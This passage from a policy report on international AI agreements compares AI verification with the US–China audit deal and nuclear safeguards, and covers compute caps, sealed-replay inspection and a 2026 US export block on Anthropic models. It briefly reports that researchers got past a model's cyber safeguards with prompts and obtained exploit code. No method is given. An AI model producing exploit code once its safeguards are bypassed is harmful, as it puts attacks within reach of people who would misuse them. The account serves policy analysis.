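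*U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) traces the dispute over US access to Chinese audit documents. In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted access on national security grounds. China and the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found that it wasn't seeing enough, and the talks stalled. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) reports that China insisted on reviewing the auditors' papers before any American saw them, and on allowing access only under a cooperative agreement. The PCAOB had faced similar legal demands elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than twenty foreign authorities, so China's laws were not unusual enough to explain its refusal.

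In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government blocked the PCAOB from inspecting auditors there for three years in a row, companies using those auditors would be removed from American exchanges. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were at risk. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China and Hong Kong were obstructing it, which started the three-year count.

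On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed a protocol. American inspectors spent the next nine weeks in Hong Kong, and PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how they tested the agreement. The board had set three conditions for complete access: it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without Chinese input, see complete papers and keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved. More than 30 staff examined eight audits at two firms. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously refused to show them, including those of large state-owned companies. They also requested two batches of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, to check that China would hand over the papers. China met both deadlines, and on 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before allowed audit records to leave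 the mainland for inspection.

Nicodemus reports that the inspections found unacceptable rates of deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, although the PCAOB had said that its early findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

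#### The price, the terms and the framing

The price of refusal changed most visibly. The PCAOB says that the act gave it the leverage to obtain access, and the Congressional Research Service thinks that the act "likely prompted" China to agree. The acceptance condition used earlier, *pB − E − S > 0*, assumed that refusing costs nothing. If refusal costs a state *C*, it accepts when

$$pB - E - S > -C.$$

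An agreement that would leave a state 20 units worse off becomes worth signing once refusing would leave it more than 20 units worse off, though the loss of sovereignty may be as great as before.

China's terms also changed. In April 2022, before the protocol, its securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead inspections on Chinese soil. For sensitive information, the protocol introduced "view only" procedures, which let American inspectors read unredacted papers but limited their ability to take them away. Two weeks before the protocol was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure removed some of the audits whose papers China probably most wanted to protect, which made it easier for China to agree.

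The framing hardly changed. The two governments kept the text of the agreement secret, reportedly at China's request, and described it differently. American officials said they had sole discretion to choose audits and could transfer information without restriction. China's regulator described the oversight as "mutual" and "reciprocal", and said Chinese authorities would obtain all the materials and hand them over under Chinese data laws. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes that the regulator also said its officials would take part in the interviews. China could therefore say that inspectors had gained access only through its own authorities, while the PCAOB could say that it had not been denied access.

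This is fairly good evidence for the view that interests determine what states do, since China's language stayed much the same while its conduct reversed. But concern about sovereignty seems to have mattered too. It shaped the form of the agreement and may help explain why China held out for so long when more than twenty other authorities had made a deal without such a threat. China may also have had more to hide, and the two explanations can't be separated in this dispute. The outcome doesn't show much willingness in the ordinary sense either. Chinese companies had previously enjoyed American listings without inspections, so the act left China worse off, which brings the case close to what Krasner calls coercion.

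The arrangement was still operating in 2026, though under some suspicion. In February, Paul Atkins, chair of the SEC, the US securities regulator that oversees the PCAOB, said the board's new members would examine whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit by a head of the board (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, though in 2022 they had been confined to Hong Kong. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards and that continued full access was the key to cooperation (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

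The PCAOB has kept its access partly because the threat of delisting remains. It decides each year whether it can inspect completely, and its 2022 decision restarted the countdown to delisting but did not end it, as the SEC's then chair explained in a statement carried by the legal publisher CCH. Congress shortened that countdown from three years to two the same month.

An AI agreement could copy parts of the arrangement that lets the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect Chinese auditors. The PCAOB sees a company's secrets only where they appear in the auditor's papers. Foreign officials could likewise inspect another country's AI evaluators by reading their test records and questioning their staff, without access to the models themselves. They could also ask for a trial batch of documents before declaring themselves satisfied. The leverage would be harder to copy, because Chinese companies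 wanted American capital and could get it only on American exchanges, while a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download has much less to lose from exclusion. AI test records could also be riskier to share than old audit files, because they might show a rival how to get the most out of a new model.

### What rivals could share safely

Governments can avoid some of these disputes by sharing things that a rival can't use to build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) tries to identify them by considering whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the government sharing, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

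The paper applies these tests to four kinds of work and judges two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on. One is research on verification, which develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming something that both sides already know gives little away. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre learn how its security works, or that one side builds a flaw into the checking method to cheat later. Developing the method in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second danger.

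The other easier area is shared protocols, including standards for reporting AI incidents. These mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before a developer has to report it, and what information should go to whom. Each would then collect reports at home under its own laws. But Bucknall and colleagues see a risk that states will use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

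Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are harder. Computing power that two countries buy for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Evaluators look for the prompts and techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and a rival can use them to improve its own model. A test of whether a model can attack power grids may also reveal what the testers know about their own grid. But the paper doesn't recommend that governments avoid these areas altogether. Testing whether a model spreads false or biased content would reveal much less, and some software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, is already public.

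These are expert judgements, and the paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation or test its conclusions on an actual agreement. They do suggest how the information in the hospital case could be ranked by risk. A short report in an agreed format gives a rival almost nothing to build with. A full test log is riskier, since it may show how the testers got the model to misbehave, and sharing unpublished weights would give the rival the model itself. Under Article 36, however, a developer needs approval for the two-page report just as it does for the weights.

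China could fix this and keep its approval requirement by approving in advance any report that follows an agreed format and leaves out personal data and undisclosed software flaws. The limited deal on AI incidents that it reached with the United States in September 2026 would be a good place to try this. A standing approval would be inexpensive and reveal few secrets, so a refusal to grant one would be better evidence of a sovereignty objection than article 36 is.

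## Capability limits agreed between states and limits imposed by one state

Capability limits are the hardest of the three safety constraints to agree on because they bind the leading states most, and those states may be unable to repair a mistake. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States kept to a limit while China secretly ignored it for that long, the lead could disappear, and no treaty clause would restore it. Without a limit, a state could make an equally permanent mistake by releasing a dangerous model, which Barnett warns nobody can reliably recall.

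No states have publicly agreed with each other to limit the capabilities of frontier models. But the United States has imposed limits unilaterally, and other governments' reactions offer some evidence of what they object to.

### The Fable block

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off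 both models for everyone, including Americans.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response for a loss of trust. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. When it repeated the demonstration on other models, all of them could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

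The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that a company could break the order without noticing, for example if its sales software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to Fable.

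It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A user in Berlin who sends a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, but it could argue that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument unconvincing, because the same rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer it. At least one company sued on 23 June. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not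 cover it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers were due to get Fable back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to watch for security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. The company also promised to give American officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards.

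The block therefore ended with more external evaluation and information sharing, but only for one government. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the order's wording covered its British staff like any other foreigners. Investing in its own evaluators gave the UK no more say than an allied government without any.

### Why the reaction centred on the switch

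Two days after the order, the European Commission said that the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reports that allies arrived unsettled at the G7 meeting that week, and that Europe's efforts to become less dependent on American technology received a boost.

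The order's terms explain much of this. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept access while a German hospital's security team lost it. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, and allied governments had even less information to assess, but the loss of the models was obvious within hours. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the block also hurt cyber defenders, the people most likely to need the models if the danger was real.

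The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and the Commission did not object to governments having the power to block one. It complained publicly that Europeans had been treated differently, which is at least partly about authority. But European companies had also lost a product they were using, and they would have complained about that no matter who made the decision.

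### Chip controls and remote access

The United States has also limited foreign AI by restricting hardware exports. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, tightening the rules several times. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended limits to much of the world and briefly put the weights of some models on the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

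The controls did not stop Chinese engineers from using advanced chips through cloud services. Rozenshtein explains that the bill the House passed in January would extend American export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Under such a law, a data centre in Malaysia might need the US government's permission to serve Chinese customers. That would reduce the Malaysian government's interdependence sovereignty and arguably its Westphalian sovereignty too, since a foreign authority would help decide what happens on its territory.

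The chip controls may have limited China less than Washington intended. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that three years of tightening the controls opened no lasting gap and may have pushed China to build cheaper models and release them for free.

The Chinese government has accepted slower AI progress when the choice was its own. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it because it wanted demand to go to Chinese manufacturers. The H200 was better than the domestic chips available to the laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't putting the AI race above everything else. Beijing also gave up some AI capability for the sake of sovereignty. But it did so to make China stronger later, and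 no outsider could hold it to the decision, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would respond to a treaty.

### Whether imposed limits harden other states

Most commentators think such measures make cooperation harder. Graylin and Rosenwasser list some quick responses to the Fable block. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

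These responses show that sellers saw an opportunity. Competitive models take too long to train for the block to have influenced much more than the timing and advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. Chinese open models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. That rise began long before the block, and Chinese models are cheap. None of this shows whether a government has become less willing to sign an agreement.

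Governments' later actions give a slightly different impression. The European Commission's president signed the September Call for Control three months after the Commission protested against the block. A government that has just lost access without warning may well prefer agreed thresholds, since it would have a say in them. Similarly, years of chip controls did not stop China from making a limited deal with the United States on AI incidents. Neither example is strong evidence, because the July cyber incidents came in between and the constraints in the September call would fall mainly on American companies. No public study appears to compare governments' positions on a specific capability limit before and after June.

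Limits imposed by one state may indirectly damage the prospects for agreed ones. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that any limit Washington proposes is another attempt to keep China behind, and chip controls give them more reason. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips from a few well-known suppliers. The block gave other countries a reason to build on open models, as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already done with China's Qwen for national projects. Open models make any limit harder to enforce, as Barnett argued.

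Any state that signs a limit with the United States will wonder whether the US government can control its own companies. The block may have helped here, because in June a leading developer withdrew its best models within hours of receiving the government's letter. But the government reversed its decision after eighteen days, for reasons it has not fully explained. A treaty partner would therefore know that the United States can comply with a limit, but would not know how long it would choose to do so.

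### A limit with a way out

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers how an agreed limit could end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement capping the computing power used to train a model, while a few weaker states stay outside. The cap slows progress but doesn't stop it, because developers would keep finding better data and methods. The paper also assumes that no signatory can shut down another's AI development, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

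Governments would want a way to loosen or end the limit because they may change their minds about the danger and would forgo economic gains for as long as the limit lasted. The paper proposes "relaxation conditions". Once the parties meet them, the cap rises step by step or, in the most extreme case, the agreement ends.

The paper grades seven approaches. "Accuracy" here means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen.

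| When the limit is relaxed | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Sovereignty preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless all parties consent | Medium | High | Low |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| When a party withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
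| After enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| On conditions the parties agree later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

No way of deciding when a capability limit ends does well on both accuracy and sovereignty. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models the day after the limit expires. If the decision depends on incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. A joint global project might become more powerful than some of its members, and if the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

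The paper therefore combines several approaches. The cap would apply from the start and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. Throughout, a party could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

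This protects sovereignty strongly, perhaps too strongly, because a leading state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal, decline the extension and wait for the cap to expire. The paper suggests that a subset of signatories could decide when unanimity looks unlikely. That would prevent a single state from waiting out the cap, but states would again give up some sovereignty.

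A simple calculation shows when the paper's claim that too little sovereignty invites violations would hold. Suppose a signatory has decided to build above the cap. Leaving lawfully costs it *L*, in delay and reputation. Cheating costs it *R* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *q*. Cheating is cheaper when

$$qR < L.$$

If a government loses 50 when caught cheating (R) and the chance of detection (q) is 0.4, its expected loss from cheating is 20. It will leave openly if it loses only 10 by leaving lawfully, but it will cheat if leaving means losing 30. Raising the chance of detection to 0.8 increases the expected loss from cheating to 40, so the government will leave openly even if it loses 30 by doing so. Agreements with weak verification therefore need easy exits, and better verification allows stricter terms. An open departure also warns the other parties, which is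 valuable when the danger is a secret training run.

History only partly supports the claim. The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each party set its own targets and leave with a year's notice, a right the United States has used twice. Yet by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted plans due that February. Evidently, preserving sovereignty does not make governments comply when they have other priorities. The stricter Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships and barred parties from leaving before the end of 1936. The paper considers it a relative success, although several parties violated its spirit or its terms. It proposes dropping the withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no state outside it could build frontier AI.

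### Checking a limit without reading the model

A government could hide a forbidden training run, so a cap needs verification. The most intrusive kind would let foreign inspectors read a company's code, data and weights, which few leading states would allow. Less intrusive methods rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and weeks or months.

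| Method | What inspectors measure | What stays hidden | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Location and rough size of large data centres | Everything the chips compute | A way to tell training from serving customers, or to find small and disguised sites |
| Chip registers and spot counts | Number and type of chips at declared sites | What the chips compute | Complete records of chips already sold, smuggled or made at home |
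| Slower links between groups of chips | Speed of the connections | The data passing through them | Confidence that developers can't learn to train over slow links |
| Replaying samples of past work | Whether the work matches what the host declared | Weights, training data and customers' requests | Recorders and a sealed facility that rivals both trust |
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of how much work a chip did | The content of the work | Protection against a state that owns the chip and can take it apart |

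Replaying samples could reveal a lot about a run's size while exposing little about the model. It would work roughly as follows.

1. The host declares its data centres, and inspectors attach recorders that the host has also examined. The recordings stay on the site, encrypted.
2. For each short stretch of work, the host gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the recording. They can't reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but the host can't alter the recording later without producing a different one.
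3. The host declares what each stretch was, for example part of a permitted training run or answers to customers.
4. The inspectors choose some stretches at random. The host loads those recordings into a sealed computer that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside.
5. The sealed computer repeats the work, compares it with the fingerprint and the declaration, and reports only whether they match. The two sides then erase its memory.

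The number of samples determines how much confidence this gives. Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips, each doing an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a year they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷. If the agreed cap is 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a run that just exceeds it takes up about 0.8% of the year's work. If *f* is the share of falsely declared work and the inspectors replay *k* equal stretches, they catch at least one false stretch with probability

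$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

If f is 0.8%, inspectors have about a 55% chance of detecting the run with a hundred samples, 91% with three hundred and 99% with six hundred. Taking more samples takes more time and puts more secret material through the sealed computer, so greater certainty for the inspectors means less privacy for the host. Even in a perfect system, fingerprints and declarations show how busy the site is and roughly how it divides its work between training and serving customers.

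Even a small exemption could undermine the agreement. A defence ministry might ask inspectors to leave out 1% of the site's work because it is military, but that 1% amounts to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the entire forbidden run. An agreement that protects military secrets therefore has to let the sealed computer check military work too, without revealing what the work was.

Nobody has yet built this kind of verification system for use between rivals. AI chips round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences, and a state might hide cheating within that tolerance. Much of modern training consists of models generating answers and learning from the good ones, and generating those answers can look like ordinary service to customers. Either side might also try to plant a flaw in the recorders, a danger Bucknall and colleagues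 identified in verification research generally.

Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Ten thousand such chips in a hidden data centre would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and replaying samples from declared sites would never reveal it. Inspectors would also need chip records, satellite images, intelligence and protection for employees who report a secret project. The cap would have to fall over time, because better methods let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

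*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions a stronger arrangement proposed by other researchers, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would make cheating much harder. It would also permanently give foreign governments the kind of switch that alarmed Europe in June, although every signatory would have one over the others.

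### What design could change for a leading state

A well-designed agreement can reduce the authority a leading state gives up, which lowers the sovereignty cost in the acceptance condition used earlier. It can leave decisions about relaxing the limits to the parties, give them a lawful way to leave, and let inspectors check a training run without reading the model. Verification also makes the other side more likely to comply, which probably matters more to a government worried about losing a seven-month lead.

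The United States' conduct in June suggests that its objection to internationally agreed limits is partly about who decides. That month it cut off users worldwide from Anthropic's best models, yet in September it told the UN Security Council that it saw no reason to press the pause button. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Washington will evidently accept some commercial loss for security when it makes the decision itself. But the block was short and left Anthropic free to keep developing new models, whereas a cap on training would cost far more.

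An agreement might therefore have a better chance if each state enforced the cap through its own law and let the others check the results. The United States isn't ready for that either. Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the country has no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic, which opposed the June order, supports a power to block unsafe models under a clear statute. A government with such a statute could offer to apply the same test as its rival, which other states could verify much more easily than a secret letter.

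For China, an agreed cap would also have to address American export controls on chips. If the controls stayed in place, China would be consenting to one limit while still subject to another that the United States had imposed. The United States could offer to relax some controls at sites that accept verification. China would then get something in return for the sovereignty it gave up, and inspectors would have a better record of where the chips are.

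Even so, an agreement's design is most likely to persuade a leading state that already fears a rival's AI, or its own, enough to want a limit, and could then determine whether that state signs. Design will do little to persuade a government that expects to win the race safely, because it would still be giving up its lead, however unintrusive the inspections. And until rivals have tested a method like sealed replay on each other's data centres, even a frightened government would have to take most of the other side's compliance on trust.

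## What disputes over nuclear inspection show

Rival states have faced the same problem of trusting each other's declarations about nuclear weapons. Since 1946, governments have argued about whether foreigners may inspect reactors, enrichment plants and missile factories. These disputes provide the longest record of sovereign states admitting or refusing inspectors. Several states that objected on grounds of sovereignty later opened their plants to inspection, so the record offers some evidence of what changes a government's mind.

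### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest and send inspectors into every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, only as each stage of international control came into force.

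Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before they settled the controls. Gromyko also argued that removing the veto violated the UN Charter, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Time reports that the Soviets also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security. The commission approved the plan on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The US Department of Energy describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. That June the Soviet Union proposed its own control commission, with limited inspection rights and subject to the Security Council veto, which would have let Moscow block any action on the inspectors' findings.

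The Soviet government had reason to fear an authority in which America's friends would outvote it. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". If that is right, no redesign of the inspections would have won Soviet consent. Baruch never tested this. The United States could have given up the ban on vetoes to see whether the Soviet position changed. It would have lost little by doing so, because a state willing to build bombs in secret would probably ignore a punishment too.

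### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and its early safeguards covered only particular plants and materials, usually ones that a country had imported on condition that it accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members but five promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty lets the other five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons and obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

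Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, a state tells the agency what material it has and where, and provides the designs of its plants. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For each plant they calculate

$$U = I_0 + A - R - I_1,$$

where I₀ is the stock at the start of the period, A is what arrived, R is what left, I₁ is the stock at the end and U is the material unaccounted for. A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200, ships 150 and ends with 548 is missing 2 kg. Inspectors then have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth,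 so accounts alone are not enough.

Inspectors can also learn little from the accounts about material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it report on much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The host state may still protect commercial secrets.

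The treaty requires the basic agreement but leaves the protocol voluntary, so accepting the protocol is a better sign of willingness. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had the protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought both into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The same statement reports that the agency has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use in 75 states. The agency is still checking for undeclared activity in another 63 states that have accepted the protocol.

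These numbers overstate how much most governments gave up. In 2025, 99 of the states had a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The agency concentrates on the others. It estimates how quickly each could obtain material for a bomb, and inspects most intensively where that could happen quickly and the material is sensitive. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025, 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

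The states that had something to lose are the more useful tests.

| Case | Sovereignty argument | What others offered | What the state accepted | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946–47 | Losing the veto violates the UN Charter | American disarmament in stages, after controls | Inspection subject to its own veto | Security: Stalin wanted a bomb |
| West Germany and Japan, 1967–77 | Unequal treatment and industrial espionage | Limits on access; voluntary inspections in the US and UK | Safeguards on all material, and later the protocol | Security: reliance on American protection |
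| Brazil and Argentina, 1985–98 | The NPT discriminates | Equal rights to inspect each other | Safeguards on all material; Brazil still refuses the protocol | Change of regime |
| India, 2005–14 | The NPT discriminates | Nuclear trade without joining the treaty | Safeguards on sites it classed as civil | Trade |
| North Korea, 1993–2003 | Military sites are off limits | Security assurances, reactors and fuel oil | Eight years of a monitored freeze, then withdrawal | Security: it wanted a bomb |
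| Iran, 2015–26 | A right to enrich; territorial integrity | Relief from sanctions; later, a gradual return of inspectors | The protocol until 2021; since the 2025 attacks, visits to undamaged sites only | Security and coercion |
| Soviet Union and United States, 1987 | Inspection is espionage (Soviet) | Identical rights for both sides | Foreign inspectors living beside missile plants | Change of leadership |

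### West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan had large civil nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons. Both feared that inspectors would pass their companies' designs to competitors in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, whose own plants would face no inspection. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, compared the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Treaty of Versailles.

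In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer within days. Everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, so the offer was useful because it placed some of the same inspection burden on American companies as on their German and Japanese competitors.

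The negotiators also wrote limits into the standard agreement. Inspectors would normally visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant and had to protect commercial secrets, and the host state could reject individual inspectors. The European Community kept its own inspectors, whose work the IAEA would check, and Japan obtained comparable treatment for its national system.

West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, five weeks after Willy Brandt's more conciliatory government took office. The timing suggests that the change of government mattered more than the concessions. But West Germany ratified only in 1975 and Japan only in 1976, after both knew what inspections would involve. Both also relied on the United States for protection and reactor fuel, which would have made it hard to refuse permanently. The concessions probably affected when and on what terms they joined more than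 whether they joined.

The original objection has faded. In June 2026 Japan's mission in Vienna called the country a "model state" for safeguards. But the concessions that reassured German and Japanese industry, which focused inspections on declared material and agreed points, also made it easier for Iraq to hide a programme.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina rejected the NPT for decades because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. Both built enrichment plants outside safeguards, and each suspected the other. After military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, their presidents began to visit each other's secret plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Later that year they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

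Neither Argentina nor Brazil belonged to the NPT at the time; Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had therefore accepted the treaty's inspections while still rejecting the treaty as unfair, which is good evidence that a state can object to one arrangement on sovereignty grounds without objecting to inspectors in general. Each country also gained the authority to inspect its neighbour's plants, as people who think sovereignty framing can help would predict.

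The best alternative explanation is the return of elected governments in Argentina and Brazil, which had less use for secret military projects and more interest in foreign technology and credit. This is only a partial explanation, because the military governments had already settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The two countries were also fairly mild rivals that had not fought each other since the 1850s.

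Brazil still declines the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Nobody has shown that Brazil has a current weapons programme to hide, so this may be the best nuclear example of a state refusing a constraint because it treats the issue as a matter of sovereignty. But Brazil does have other secrets to protect. In 2004 it put up screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and the IAEA accepted a partial view. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

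A proposed American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia lends some support to Brazil's complaint about unequal treatment. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Brazil could fairly ask why it should accept more inspection than Washington requires of a country it would supply.

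### India's bargain

India refused to sign the NPT and called it discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries then formed a group to restrict nuclear trade. By the 2000s India's reactors were short of uranium.

In 2005 India agreed with the United States to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under permanent safeguards. It listed 14 of its 22 power reactors as civil and kept the rest available for its weapons programme. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in 2008 that let it buy fuel and reactors without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its nuclear weapons. India also accepted an additional protocol, which followed in 2014 and was much narrower than the ones most states accept.

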